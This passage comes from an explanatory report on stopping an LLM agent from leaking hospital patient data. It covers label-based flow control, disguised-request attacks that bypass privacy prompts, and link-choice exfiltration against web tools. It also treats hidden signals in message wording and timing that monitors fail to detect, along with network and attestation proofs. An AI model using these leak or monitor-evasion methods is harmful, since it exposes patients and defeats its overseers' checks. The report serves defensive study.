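They therefore counted approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the whole benchmark. Label checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, at similar completion rates. Their agent, Prudentia, also shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

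Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for making private data public, because whether sharing is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

The hospital should therefore compare a labelled agent with how its staff would work without one. Labels save time if a doctor would otherwise approve every letter. If the hospital would otherwise let an unprotected agent send letters alone, the labelled agent completes fewer tasks, but the unprotected one would be unsafe to use.

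### Defences that let the model decide

Many systems have no labels and only instruct the model to protect private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) shows how ordinary-looking requests can get around such instructions.

One of the defences they attacked, SPR-D2, is a prompt that sets a strict procedure for when someone asks for information. The agent must check who is asking, request consent from the person the data is about and wait for a reply from that person's verified account. Attacks from earlier research had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items from agents with this prompt. But the procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information.

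In the paper's main example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife wants it. The researchers tried three ways of disguising the request as routine work and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked. They then repeated the attacks against their own defence, FlowSeal.

| Attack | What the attacker asks the agent to do | Leaked with SPR-D2 | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
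| Collaborative Workspace Lure | Fill in a section of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Semantic Obfuscation Attack | Delete the wrong entries from a list about the man | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Channel Decoupling Attack | Reply "completed" by email and put the details in a shared document | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(The paper's text gives 38.5% for SPR-D2 in the last row.) The list attack was the most effective because the agent only deleted the false entries, leaving the true ones, and didn't have to write anything private.

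FlowSeal puts the check outside the agent's conversation. The owner of the data, or software that reads existing access lists, first registers the sensitive records and the people who may receive them. Code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to forbidden ones. If the recipient is unknown and protected records are involved, a separate model compares those records with the outgoing text and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker's cover story has no effect on it.

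The release check is therefore only partly deterministic. Code decides when the check runs, but a model makes the final decision about unknown recipients, and the paper's proof of confidentiality excludes that model's errors. The model sometimes missed paraphrased information, and in one case a health detail leaked because nobody had registered it. But the researchers couldn't remove it, because when they made FlowSeal refuse every message the model would have checked, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

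With the model in place, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of those tasks, compared with 44.7% for SPR-D2 and 75.9% for the best of the other defences. These tasks didn't require the agent to share anything private. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have shared, while four other defences delivered 61.0% to 85.6%. One reason was that the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. This would be a serious problem in a hospital where the agent's job is to send patient data to the right specialist.

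In a further test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack extracted 34.7% of the items when the agent used PrivacyChecker, a defence that only advises the agent, and none when it used FlowSeal.

FIDES checks its policies in ordinary code, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to write that it also leaves enforcement to the model. They did not test FIDES against their attacks. If the man's diagnosis were labeled with the right list of readers, a permitted-flow check should stop the agent from writing it into a document that his ex-wife can open.

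### How to release a result

The hospital can use labels to identify messages that need a release decision, but a person or an automated system still has to make that decision. There are four common ways to make it, and the hospital may need several.

A doctor can review each message, and knows that the cardiologist needs the drug list but not the woman's old psychiatric notes, which a list of permitted readers can't express. But Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both warn that people asked to approve too many messages stop reading them. An attacker may also influence what the approval screen displays. It would help to show the recipient and the origin of each passage next to the draft, using labels that the attacker can't change. Even a careful doctor won't notice information hidden in the wording of an ordinary letter.

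The hospital can also replace free text with a fixed format. A booking request might contain only a clinic from an approved list, one of three levels of urgency and a date, with software rejecting anything else. However, even a one-word answer can reveal a secret, such as whether a patient has HIV. Several small answers can also carry more information together. A form with 20 yes-or-no fields has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, enough to give every patient in a large hospital a different code.

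For research and planning, the hospital may need to release only totals or averages. Each figure can be harmless while two together expose a person. Suppose the agent reports that ten patients on a ward drink an average of 12 units of alcohol a week. One patient goes home, and the next report gives an average of 8 units for the remaining nine. Anyone who knows who left can calculate that patient's intake:

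10 × 12 − 9 × 8 = 48 units a week

A rule against reporting on groups smaller than five would not have prevented this. Noninterference would not have either, because Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude what people can infer from information they were allowed to see. The hospital has to compare each new figure with earlier ones or add a random error to every figure. Adding errors makes the figures less accurate, and if the agent adds a fresh error each time, someone can ask the same question repeatedly and average out the errors.

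De-identification removes names, birth dates and patient numbers from medical records. It fails when the remaining details still point to one person, such as a retired teacher who lives in a lighthouse cottage. Whether they do depends on what the reader already knows, which a hospital can't predict. Free text is especially hard to clean because such details can appear anywhere in it. De-identification also doesn't work for a referral letter to a cardiologist, who has to know who the patient is.

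### Colleagues without access

Sensitive data can reach the wrong person without leaving the network. A receptionist who asks the agent why an appointment moved might learn that the patient is having chemotherapy.

A simple protection is to have the agent search with the permissions of the person asking rather than with an account that can open everything. The hospital should also treat every answer on a screen as a message and check that the person may read it. FIDES doesn't check answers to the user by default because Costa and colleagues assume they don't need it, but they describe where to add a check. If the agent posts in a staff chat, everyone in the chat has to be on the list of permitted readers.

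Shared memory can carry data from one user's session to another's. The agent might save a note about the chemotherapy during a doctor's session and later load it into the receptionist's session. The harness should store a list of permitted readers with each note and load the note only for someone on that list. Checking only the finished answer would work less well, because a single restricted note in the context could block every answer the receptionist needs.

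### Models trained on patient records

The hospital might train a model on 10,000 old referral letters so that it learns the house style. Such a model can also memorise passages and repeat them to anyone who uses it. Its weights derive from every letter, so the usual rule for combining labels applies:

readers(model) = readers(letter 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(letter 10,000)

Probably no one has treated all those patients, so the list would be empty and nobody could use the model. If the hospital uses the model anyway, it is making a release decision about all 10,000 letters.

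The risk is limited while the model runs inside the boundary and only clinical staff can use it. If the hospital gives a copy to a software company or another hospital, any letters the model has memorised go with it, and the hospital can't reliably get them back. De-identifying the letters before training would reduce this risk, but some identifying details could remain. If the hospital wants to share only its house style, it can send a template and a few invented letters.

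## Hidden signals in permitted traffic

Even if the hospital's agent sends only approved messages to approved recipients, an outsider may still learn something from its behavior, such as which web page it opens, how long it waits, or which of two equally good phrases it uses. If these choices depend on a patient's record, they carry information about the record that checking the content of each message doesn't cover.

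### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a mistake in the program's work, which produces wrong results.

In Lampson's more obvious examples, the program could save the data in a file its owner can open, or send its owner a message. It could also hide data in the bill, which the owner has to see. More subtly, it could signal to another of the owner's programs by locking and unlocking a shared file, or by making the whole computer run faster and slower. Changes in speed make a faint and noisy signal, but a suitable code can get a message through any amount of noise, as long as the program has some effect on the speed.

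Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson considered it impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. The customer could instead determine everything the owner can observe, by calculating the bill from a published formula and having the operating system hold the program to a speed the customer had specified. For customers who can accept a small leak, Lampson also offered the less demanding option of limiting how much each channel can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, limits the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

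Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close the leaks through files and bills with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Designers of agent systems still face this choice, and they mostly limit how much data covert channels can leak instead of closing them.

### How much a choice can reveal

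A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an outsider can tell n outcomes apart, one action can't distinguish more than n different secrets, and k actions can't distinguish more than nᵏ. In bits:

information from one action ≤ log₂ n

information from k actions ≤ k × log₂ n

The outcomes have to include everything the outsider can observe. Doing nothing is an outcome, and so is sending the same message a minute later.

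*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this limit to tool calls. If the software around an agent permits ten declared types of action and refuses all others, an outsider who sees only the type of each call learns at most log₂ 11, or about 3.46, bits per call. This limit doesn't cover the action's inputs, and a single free-text input of 20 letters and digits could add another 103 bits.

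If an agent may open any of 36 permitted pages on an attacker's site, its choice of page can carry up to log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits per fetch, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes at least 50 fetches. An agent that hides 2 bits in each of the 200 messages it sends a day leaks 400 bits a day.

| Secret | Size | Fetches, with 36 pages | Time, at 400 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a certain disease | 1 bit | 1 | One message |
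| An encryption key | 256 bits | 50 | Less than a day |
| A letter of 2,000 characters | 16,000 bits | 3,095 | 40 days |
| A megabyte of records | 8 million bits | About 1.5 million | About 55 years |

Limiting the rate therefore protects bulk data far better than short secrets. The channel is too slow to leak the hospital's scans and archives, but it can still leak passwords, keys, or the fact that a particular patient has HIV.

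### Choosing among permitted pages

The calculation with 36 pages applies to a real gap in OpenAI's link check, which lets an agent open an address only if that exact address was already public. Embrace The Red points out that an attacker can assign one public page to each letter and digit. Many blogs already have 36 pages in a search index. An agent that follows planted instructions can then spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order, and every address passes the check. With 4,096 pages, each fetch would carry 12 bits, so the key would need 22 fetches.

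This doesn't contradict OpenAI's limited claim for the check, and Rehberger, the blog's author, reports that the company's technical paper also mentions the trick.

Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same page twice in a session. Either would hide or prevent the repeated visits needed to spell out data. Without repeats, 36 pages can carry at most about 140 bits per session, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to visit some or all of them in sequence. If the requests arrived in a jumbled order, the attacker would learn only which pages the agent opened, and the limit would fall to 36 bits. But a site with 100 pages could still carry the whole key in 41 ordered visits, so the remedy works only against small sites.

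Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this kind of leak to get personal details out of Claude. Claude could not write a secret into an address, because Anthropic's web tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Paul used the links. He built a site that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following prepared links one letter at a time. Anthropic had already found the problem itself, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. Claude can still choose among search results, but an attacker would find it harder to control enough of them.

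### Six signals in web requests

An agent can reveal private information through its choices without following any hostile instruction. Suppose the hospital's agent looks up treatments for the woman with dementia and an irregular heartbeat. A medical page contains an attacker's "further reading" link to a list of articles about the heart, the kidneys, diabetes and pregnancy. The agent opens the heart article because it is relevant, and the attacker's server then offers narrower topics.

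Liang, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (November 2026). They first compared six kinds of signal, using a page that offered four topics, only one of which matched what the agent was looking for. For each kind, they recorded how often the agent produced a readable signal and how often they could then infer the right topic. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

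| Signal | What the outsider observes | Signal appeared | Right topic inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which page the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Presence | Whether a request arrives at all | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Count | How many requests arrive | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order | The sequence of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Size | How much data the agent fetches | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| Timing | How long the agent waits | 87.3% | 58.6% |

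The four topics set a ceiling of 2 bits per signal. For equally likely topics, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns the error rate, e, into a minimum:

information ≥ log₂ n − h(e) − e × log₂(n − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Each readable choice carried at least 1.57 bits and each readable delay at least 0.37. Delays are much less reliable because networks are slow at unpredictable moments. But Lampson's point about noise still applies, and an agent working for the attacker could in principle send a 256-bit key through its delays in about 800 attempts.

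The agent's choices also become less reliable as the questions get harder. Accuracy fell to 50% with 16 topics on a page, and to 13% when the 16 topics overlapped. Liang and colleagues therefore built an attack that uses broad questions followed by narrower ones, and stores the answers between visits.

The researchers tested the attack on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, with three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 Stack Exchange questions and 378 conversation turns with 26 invented people. The attack got a usable series of choices for 94% of the questions, and for those it recovered the main topics with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true topics found, and 1 is perfect. The attack needed about 6.5 attempts per question. Its profiles of the invented people, with details such as location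 and employment, scored 0.80.

The researchers checked that the information came from the agents' choices by replacing each choice with a random one in a test with Codex. The F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.10. The set-up did help the attacker, though, because the researchers planted their link in 2,600 pages that earlier runs had shown the agents would visit. Few real attackers control so many pages that their targets will visit.

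Planted instructions to send private data to an attacker succeeded against the same agents only 0.38% of the time. Training a model to refuse such instructions doesn't help against a page that contains no harmful instructions.

Four existing defences reduced the attack's F1 score by at most 0.03. One was FIDES, whose guarantee covers copied secrets but not choices like these.

Liang and colleagues built their own defence, which downloads every page linked from an outside page, whatever the task, and lets the agent choose among the copies in private. If the agent needs something else, the software fetches it together with randomly selected pages, in random order. This cut the F1 score for questions from 0.89 to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page fetches.

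This protects a hospital less than it seems to. The attacker still found 91% of the true topics, but now with more than two wrong topics for each right one. A short list that includes the patient's real disease can still do harm. The hospital's nightly copy of a drug database works better, because the hospital downloads the same file regardless of who its patients are.

### Why watching the messages is not enough

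The wording of an agent's text is another signal. A referral letter can open with "Thank you for seeing this patient" or "I would be grateful for your opinion", and neither would seem odd to a reader.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a monitor can catch hidden signals. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received made-up technical incident reports, each in one of 16 categories. For each report, the model wrote a short message, and a program read the category from it. Each report also contained a private bit that the program didn't need. A compromised sender drafted up to 16 ordinary messages and sent one whose wording encoded the private bit under a rule the attacker knew.

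The attacker recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The program chose the right category 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender, so its accuracy did not clearly reveal the leak. Monitors that checked the structure, characters or predictability of the text did no better than guessing. A monitor given the attacker's rule ranked a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one 64.5% of the time, rising to 97.2% with batches of 16 messages.

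The researchers then changed the sender so that its messages followed almost the same statistical pattern as honest ones. The sender still leaked the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and even the monitor given the rule scored close to chance, at 54% for batches of 16.

A better monitor wouldn't solve this. Pandey and colleagues prove that two senders can produce exactly the same distribution of messages even though only one reveals the private bit. Telling them apart requires a trustworthy record of which private data lay behind each message. Someone outside the hospital's boundary can't have that record without also receiving the private data. The hospital can keep one inside, but if the sender and receiver share a secret key, the monitor can miss the leak even with that record.

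### Normalising text

Since detection can fail, the hospital may do better to remove the differences that carry the signal. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that rewrites every outgoing message at one checkpoint. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and puts the fields of structured data in a standard order. It can also standardize spacing and punctuation, and replace each group of synonyms with one word.

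Metere tested it in May 2026 with 15 encoders, programs that each hide random bits in a different way, and matching decoders that tried to recover the bits. The score was the mutual information between each hidden bit, X, and the recovered bit, Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

It is 1 if the decoder always recovers the bit and 0 if the output is unrelated to the bit. The text tests used 20 trials for each encoder and setting.

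| Where the encoder hid the data | Left over in the default mode | Left over with everything on |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | Nothing | Nothing |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, encoded blocks of text | Everything | Nothing |
| Time between messages | No limit applied | Nothing |
| Average brightness of a series of images | Up to 3 bits per image | Up to 3 bits per image |

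With all its protections on, the software reduced the capacity of 14 of the 15 encoders to zero, including several that hid data in images and sound. The default mode is much weaker because Metere didn't want a new installation to damage legitimate messages. It flags odd spacing, synonyms and similar signals but lets them through, and on average it removed only 60.2% of the text channels' capacity.

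Brightness is the exception because making every image equally bright would ruin the images. The software rounds each image's brightness to one of eight levels, so it can carry at most 3 bits (log₂ 8), and 86 images could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The software also doesn't alter any image or sound file with a valid signature from an approved program, so an attacker who takes over such a program can get files through unchanged until the program restarts.

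These results cover only the 15 encoders that Metere tried. A rule that replaces listed synonyms can't catch a phrase that isn't on the list, and an agent could still send a signal by mentioning the patient's drugs before or after the symptoms. An agent that knew the rules could also choose between drafts that still differ after the rewriting. To address this, Metere's software can optionally have another language model rephrase the whole message, but the benchmark didn't include that option. That model could also follow instructions hidden in the message.

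In a hospital, rewriting may also change a letter's medical meaning. "Severe" and "marked" may be synonyms in a general dictionary, but a cardiologist may read them differently. The hospital would therefore have to let a doctor check the letter after it is rewritten.

### Fixing the time and size of messages

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that would limit the same kinds of signal. An agent would have no general access to files or networks. It would declare in advance which operations a task needs, and a gateway would carry out only those. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, acknowledge that an agent could still send signals through the timing and size of its messages, whether it sends one at all, and its choice among acceptable wordings.

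The gateway in AgenticOS would hold requests and release them in fixed time windows, and pad short messages so that all blocks of data have the same size. For sensitive work, it would also require templates and limit how much an agent can send. The design is conceptual and has no measurements, so it offers no evidence of how much these steps would achieve together.

Metere measured how much information leaks through message timing. Rounding the departure times still let about a fifth of the information through. Releasing messages at a fixed interval reduced the measured leak to zero, but causes delays that users will notice.

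Even when messages are released at fixed intervals, the agent can still signal by staying silent. If the hospital releases one message every five minutes, the agent can choose 288 times a day whether to send one. Those choices could carry up to 288 bits a day, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. With hourly releases, the limit would be 24 bits a day, and sending the key would take 11 days.

The hospital can fill the empty slots with dummy messages, so that someone watching the encrypted connection sees the same traffic every day. This is a more thorough version of the padding that some chat services added after Whisper Leak. The recipient can still tell a dummy from a real message, so this doesn't help if the recipient is working with the attacker. Metere accepts that one bit will always get out through the choice of whether to send a message.

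Padding works similarly. If a letter can take up one to eight blocks, its size can reveal up to 3 bits. Padding every letter to eight blocks prevents this, but the hospital then sends a lot of empty space.

### Fixed sets of messages and a budget in bits

The hospital gets a firmer limit if the agent can send only messages from a fixed list. With K possible messages, each one reveals at most log₂ K bits, whatever the agent intends and whatever code it shares with the recipient. This limit covers only the content of the messages, so the hospital still has to control their timing.

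Pandey and colleagues added such a list to their experiment. Software read the category from each message and passed on one of 17 standard texts, one for each category and one for "rejected". The program that received them made the same decisions as before. The attacker's success rate in recovering the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, no better than guessing.

The list alone would allow up to log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits per message. The leak was much smaller because the right category depends only on the incident, so a sender that always gives the right category has no freedom left to signal anything else. It can reveal the private bit only by making mistakes. If both values of the bit are equally common in each category, and ε is the share of messages with the wrong category:

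information about the private bit ≤ 2ε

The compromised sender made 115 mistakes in 8,192 messages (1.40%), so it could leak at most about 0.028 bits per message. To leak more, it would have to get more incidents wrong, and somebody might notice.

The hospital could use this method for appointments. A booking request with one of five clinics, three levels of urgency and 30 dates has 450 possible forms, so it can carry up to 8.8 bits, and 30 requests could carry a key. If the doctor sets the clinic and the urgency, and ordinary code picks the earliest free date, the agent has nothing left to choose. The method doesn't suit a referral letter, because the cardiologist needs free text.

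For free text, Metere's software gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits each message could contain, and the software deducts them from the budget. When the budget runs out, the software delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere argues that this also limits encodings nobody has thought of, but the software can deduct only for what its scanner detects. The scanner can easily detect an unusual block of random characters, but it would probably miss a signal hidden in the choice between two ordinary sentences. The budget is a true limit only where the hospital can count the possible messages, as it can with the booking form.

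If the hospital can count the bits an agent could leak, it can replace a secret before all of it gets out. At a maximum of 10 bits a day, a 256-bit key would take at least 26 days to leak, so replacing the key every week would leave an attacker with only part of an expired key. Keeping the key out of the agent's context altogether would be better still. Neither measure works for a diagnosis, because the agent needs to read it and the patient can't change it.

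## Showing that no route out exists

The hospital's managers can be wrong about their own network, just as AWS was wrong about its sandbox, and patients and regulators have even less information. Before the agent opens its first record, the hospital can examine the network settings, the software on each machine and the hardware for evidence of what data could leave. Logs and tests can show what has left only once the agent is running.

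### Stating the claim

A checkable claim specifies the data, the boundary, the period and the adversary. "No patient data can leave" is too vague to check, and it is false because the hospital sends out referral letters.

| Part of the claim | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Data | Everything in the patient records and anything the agent derives from them, except letters a doctor has released |
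| Boundary | The agent's machine, the model server, the records system, the drug reference and the terminals where doctors read drafts |
| Period | January to March 2027, with a new check before every change to the settings |
| Adversary | Someone who controls everything the agent reads and every program it runs, but can't enter the server room |

The claim is that during this period, the adversary has no network route to take the data across the boundary. It doesn't cover signals hidden in the wording or timing of released letters, which need separate limits.

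Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service of that name, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server might extract the data that server is processing. Apple promises only that this attacker can't single out a particular user without attacking the whole system, which would probably attract attention.

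An outside audit also needs a defined scope and period. Apple (2026) published an assertion that its controls over the service's provisioning system were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined that assertion. The examination did not cover everything the servers do with user data.

### Searching the network for a path

A large hospital may have thousands of firewall rules and routes, written by different people over many years. Sending test messages can check only a tiny fraction of the possible packet headers, because even a simplified header, with two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, has 104 bits and so 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, possible values.

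Software can instead turn the settings into logic and reason about all the headers at once. Backes, Bayless and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, describe how Amazon's tool Tiros does this without sending a single packet. It joins three things into one formula:

behaviour of the components ∧ current settings ∧ "a packet can get from A to B"

The first part describes how each kind of network component works, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. In one version, this part has more than 240 logical rules. The second part is a snapshot of one customer's network, with its machines, routes and permissions. The last part is the query. A program called a solver then looks for a way to make the whole formula true. If it succeeds, the solution describes an open path. If it proves there is no solution, the model contains no path from A to B.

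Data can also leave in stages, through a machine that receives it and sends it on. Tiros has a pair of rules for chains of remote logins, and the hospital can use a similar pair for any kind of connection:

reach(x, y) ← connect(x, y)

reach(x, z) ← reach(x, y) ∧ connect(y, z)

The arrow means "if". One machine can reach a target if it is allowed to connect to the target directly, or if it can reach another machine that is allowed to.

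Suppose the hospital feeds these permissions into the solver:

| From | To | Why the rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Records system | To read patient files |
| Agent | Model server | To run the model |
| Agent | Drug reference | To check interactions |
| Agent | Doctors' terminals | To display drafts |
| Agent | Mail server | A trial last year, in which the agent emailed drafts to doctors |
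| Mail server | Internet | To send and receive mail |

The hospital asks whether the agent can reach the internet. The answer is yes, and the solver returns a counterexample:

agent → mail server → internet

Nobody had removed the mail rule when the trial ended, and an administrator who checked only the agent's machine would have found nothing wrong. The hospital deletes the rule and runs the query again, because the solver may find another path. Once the solver finds none, the hospital has proved that this model contains no route out, and it can keep the settings, the query and the result as evidence.

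The method is fast enough for everyday use. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, a typical query took 1.4 seconds with one solver, MonoSAT, and 5.1 seconds with another, Soufflé. MonoSAT could also usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 machines, which Soufflé never could. But on one network of 10,000 machines with very many open paths, MonoSAT took almost an hour, while Soufflé took 81 seconds.

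Backes and colleagues report that AWS uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for its payment-card security audits. Before building a new network, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses it to check that the design has no path an attacker could use for exfiltration. A hospital should check each proposed change in the same way, because a proof about the existing settings doesn't cover a rule added later.

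### Components missing from the model

Customers can now run such queries themselves with AWS's Reachability Analyzer. It uses the Tiros model, according to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* explains that the tool returns the shortest open path between two points or, if there is none, identifies a component that blocks the way. Users can also exclude a component and search again, for example to look for paths that bypass a firewall, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025). If the hospital excludes its firewall and the tool still finds a path to the internet, some traffic can get around the firewall.

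A related tool, Network Access Analyzer, searches for every path that matches a description, such as any path from the records system to an internet gateway. Both tools leave out parts of a real network, according to their documentation, including AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026).

| Left out | By which tool | Consequence for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses | Both | A machine can have an open IPv6 route that the analysis misses |
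| Traffic mirroring, which copies packets to another machine | Both | The copies can leave unnoticed |
| Direct Connect, a private line between AWS and a customer's building | Network Access Analyzer | A path over the line doesn't appear |
| Paths through other accounts or regions | Network Access Analyzer | A partner's account can be an exit |
| Lists of permitted domain names | Reachability Analyzer | The tool can't check an allowlist of sites |
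| All firewall rules | Network Access Analyzer | The tool reports paths that the firewall in fact blocks |

The last gap only causes false alarms, which waste an administrator's time. Most of the others are dangerous because they can make an open network look closed.

Both tools also follow a packet through the network, but a mail server accepts a message and then sends a new one. A query from the agent to the internet could therefore miss the forgotten mail rule. To catch it, the hospital would have to list every machine the agent can reach and repeat the query from each one, in effect applying the two rules for chains by hand.

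Name servers are not on either tool's list of supported components. Data leaked from AWS's own code sandbox through name lookups, so a proof from these tools would not have ruled out that leak. The hospital should compare the model with its list of services the agent depends on. Any service that isn't in the model needs separate evidence.

### Attestation step by step

Perfect network rules don't help if the agent's machine isn't running the software the hospital approved. Remote attestation lets another computer check what software the machine is running before sending it anything secret. The hospital could keep patient records encrypted and have a small key server release the decryption key only after the agent's machine passes this check.

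1. **Measurement.** As the agent's machine starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. The machine combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. **Challenge.** The key server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Signed statement.** The machine's security chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key that the agent's software has just created. The chip maker's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
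4. **Comparison.** The key server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the records key with the agent's public key and sends it. Otherwise the records stay locked.

A common way to combine the hashes is:

new measurement = hash(old measurement ∥ hash(next program))

The symbol ∥ means that the two values are joined end to end. Each step includes the previous result, so a malicious program that starts early can't remove its own trace later.

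The random number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a good statement, tampers with the machine and then sends the old statement again. The public key in the statement prevents an attacker from letting an untampered machine pass the check and then having the records key sent to a different machine.

If the hospital copies the expected value from whatever the machine reports on its first day, it will approve any malware that was already there. It should instead calculate the value from software that it has reviewed and built itself. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) proposes treating expected values as policy signed by the people responsible for data rules, so that a compromised agent can't substitute its own. Every rebuild of the software changes the measurement, so someone has to approve the new one.

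The hospital can include the machine's firewall settings in the measurement, so that the key server refuses a machine that starts with an extra route. But the measurement doesn't cover the routers and neighbouring machines, so the hospital still needs the reachability analysis for those.

### Apple's public log

A hospital can work out the expected measurement for one server, but someone with a phone can't do that for a data centre. Apple therefore publishes the measurements of all code that runs in Private Cloud Compute in a public log, and anyone could detect the removal of an entry. Before a phone sends a request, it encrypts the request's key so that only servers whose measurements match the log can use it. Apple also publishes the software as images that researchers can run on a Mac.

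Apple could still release harmful software, but the log prevents it from doing so secretly, for example by running a special version for one user. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its entry in the log or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner, so a harmful release could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

The published software has few ways to send data out. Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote login, even for emergencies. Only log entries and statistics in formats that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave a server. Each restart replaces the server's disk encryption key, making anything left on the disk unreadable.

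Outside researchers have tested some of this. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the service. They found that the devices used the published protocol and that the service's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with the service keeping no user data.

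They also found that the live servers didn't match the published source code. Each device has a token showing that it may use the service, and the published code checks the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the servers still accepted the token. Tokens meant for a single use worked between two and five times. These faults affect who can use the service and don't expose anyone's prompts, but they show that the published code is an unreliable guide to what the servers do.

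Attestation doesn't catch this kind of difference because it compares a server with the published image, which is in machine code. Apple releases only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the images from it. Researchers therefore have to study the machine code, which takes much longer. The hospital can avoid the problem by choosing software that produces an identical image whenever anyone compiles it.

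Apple's original design also relies heavily on Apple, which makes the chips, signs the software and programs the phones that do the checking. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that part of the service would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. That should make it harder to benefit from an attack like DDRop, which forged Intel's attestations. A public ledger also records all the Google hardware in the service. The full protections were to be phased in during a summer preview, so a claim about the finished system might not have been true of the service in June.

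### What a correct measurement leaves out

A matching measurement proves that the approved program started, but that program may still have a bug. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in the code that sets up a Private Cloud Compute server at startup. The bug let an attacker plant files that the server's other programs would later use. In Apple's research environment, a researcher used such a file to redirect the server's operating logs to an outside machine.

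The logs didn't contain the prompts, but Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that they revealed which app had made a request and roughly how long the prompt was. The measurement did not cover the added files, so the altered server would have looked identical to a clean one. According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, an attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000.

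The same gap can open wherever an approved program loads something that nobody measured. For an agent, this includes the settings file, the list of tools, the standing instructions and the model's weights. The security firm Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the program loads them (*PCC*, 2024). The hospital should include all these files in the measurement and make them read-only once the machine has started.

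Compromised trusted hardware is harder to deal with, because an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can sign any measurement. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog that supports trusted hardware, warns that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year. In the hospital's own server room, attestation is still good evidence against remote tampering and administrators' mistakes.

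Attestation at start-up also does not show what the agent does later. An instruction planted in a scanned letter can change the agent's behaviour without changing its programs, so the measurement stays the same.

### Attesting to an agent's behaviour

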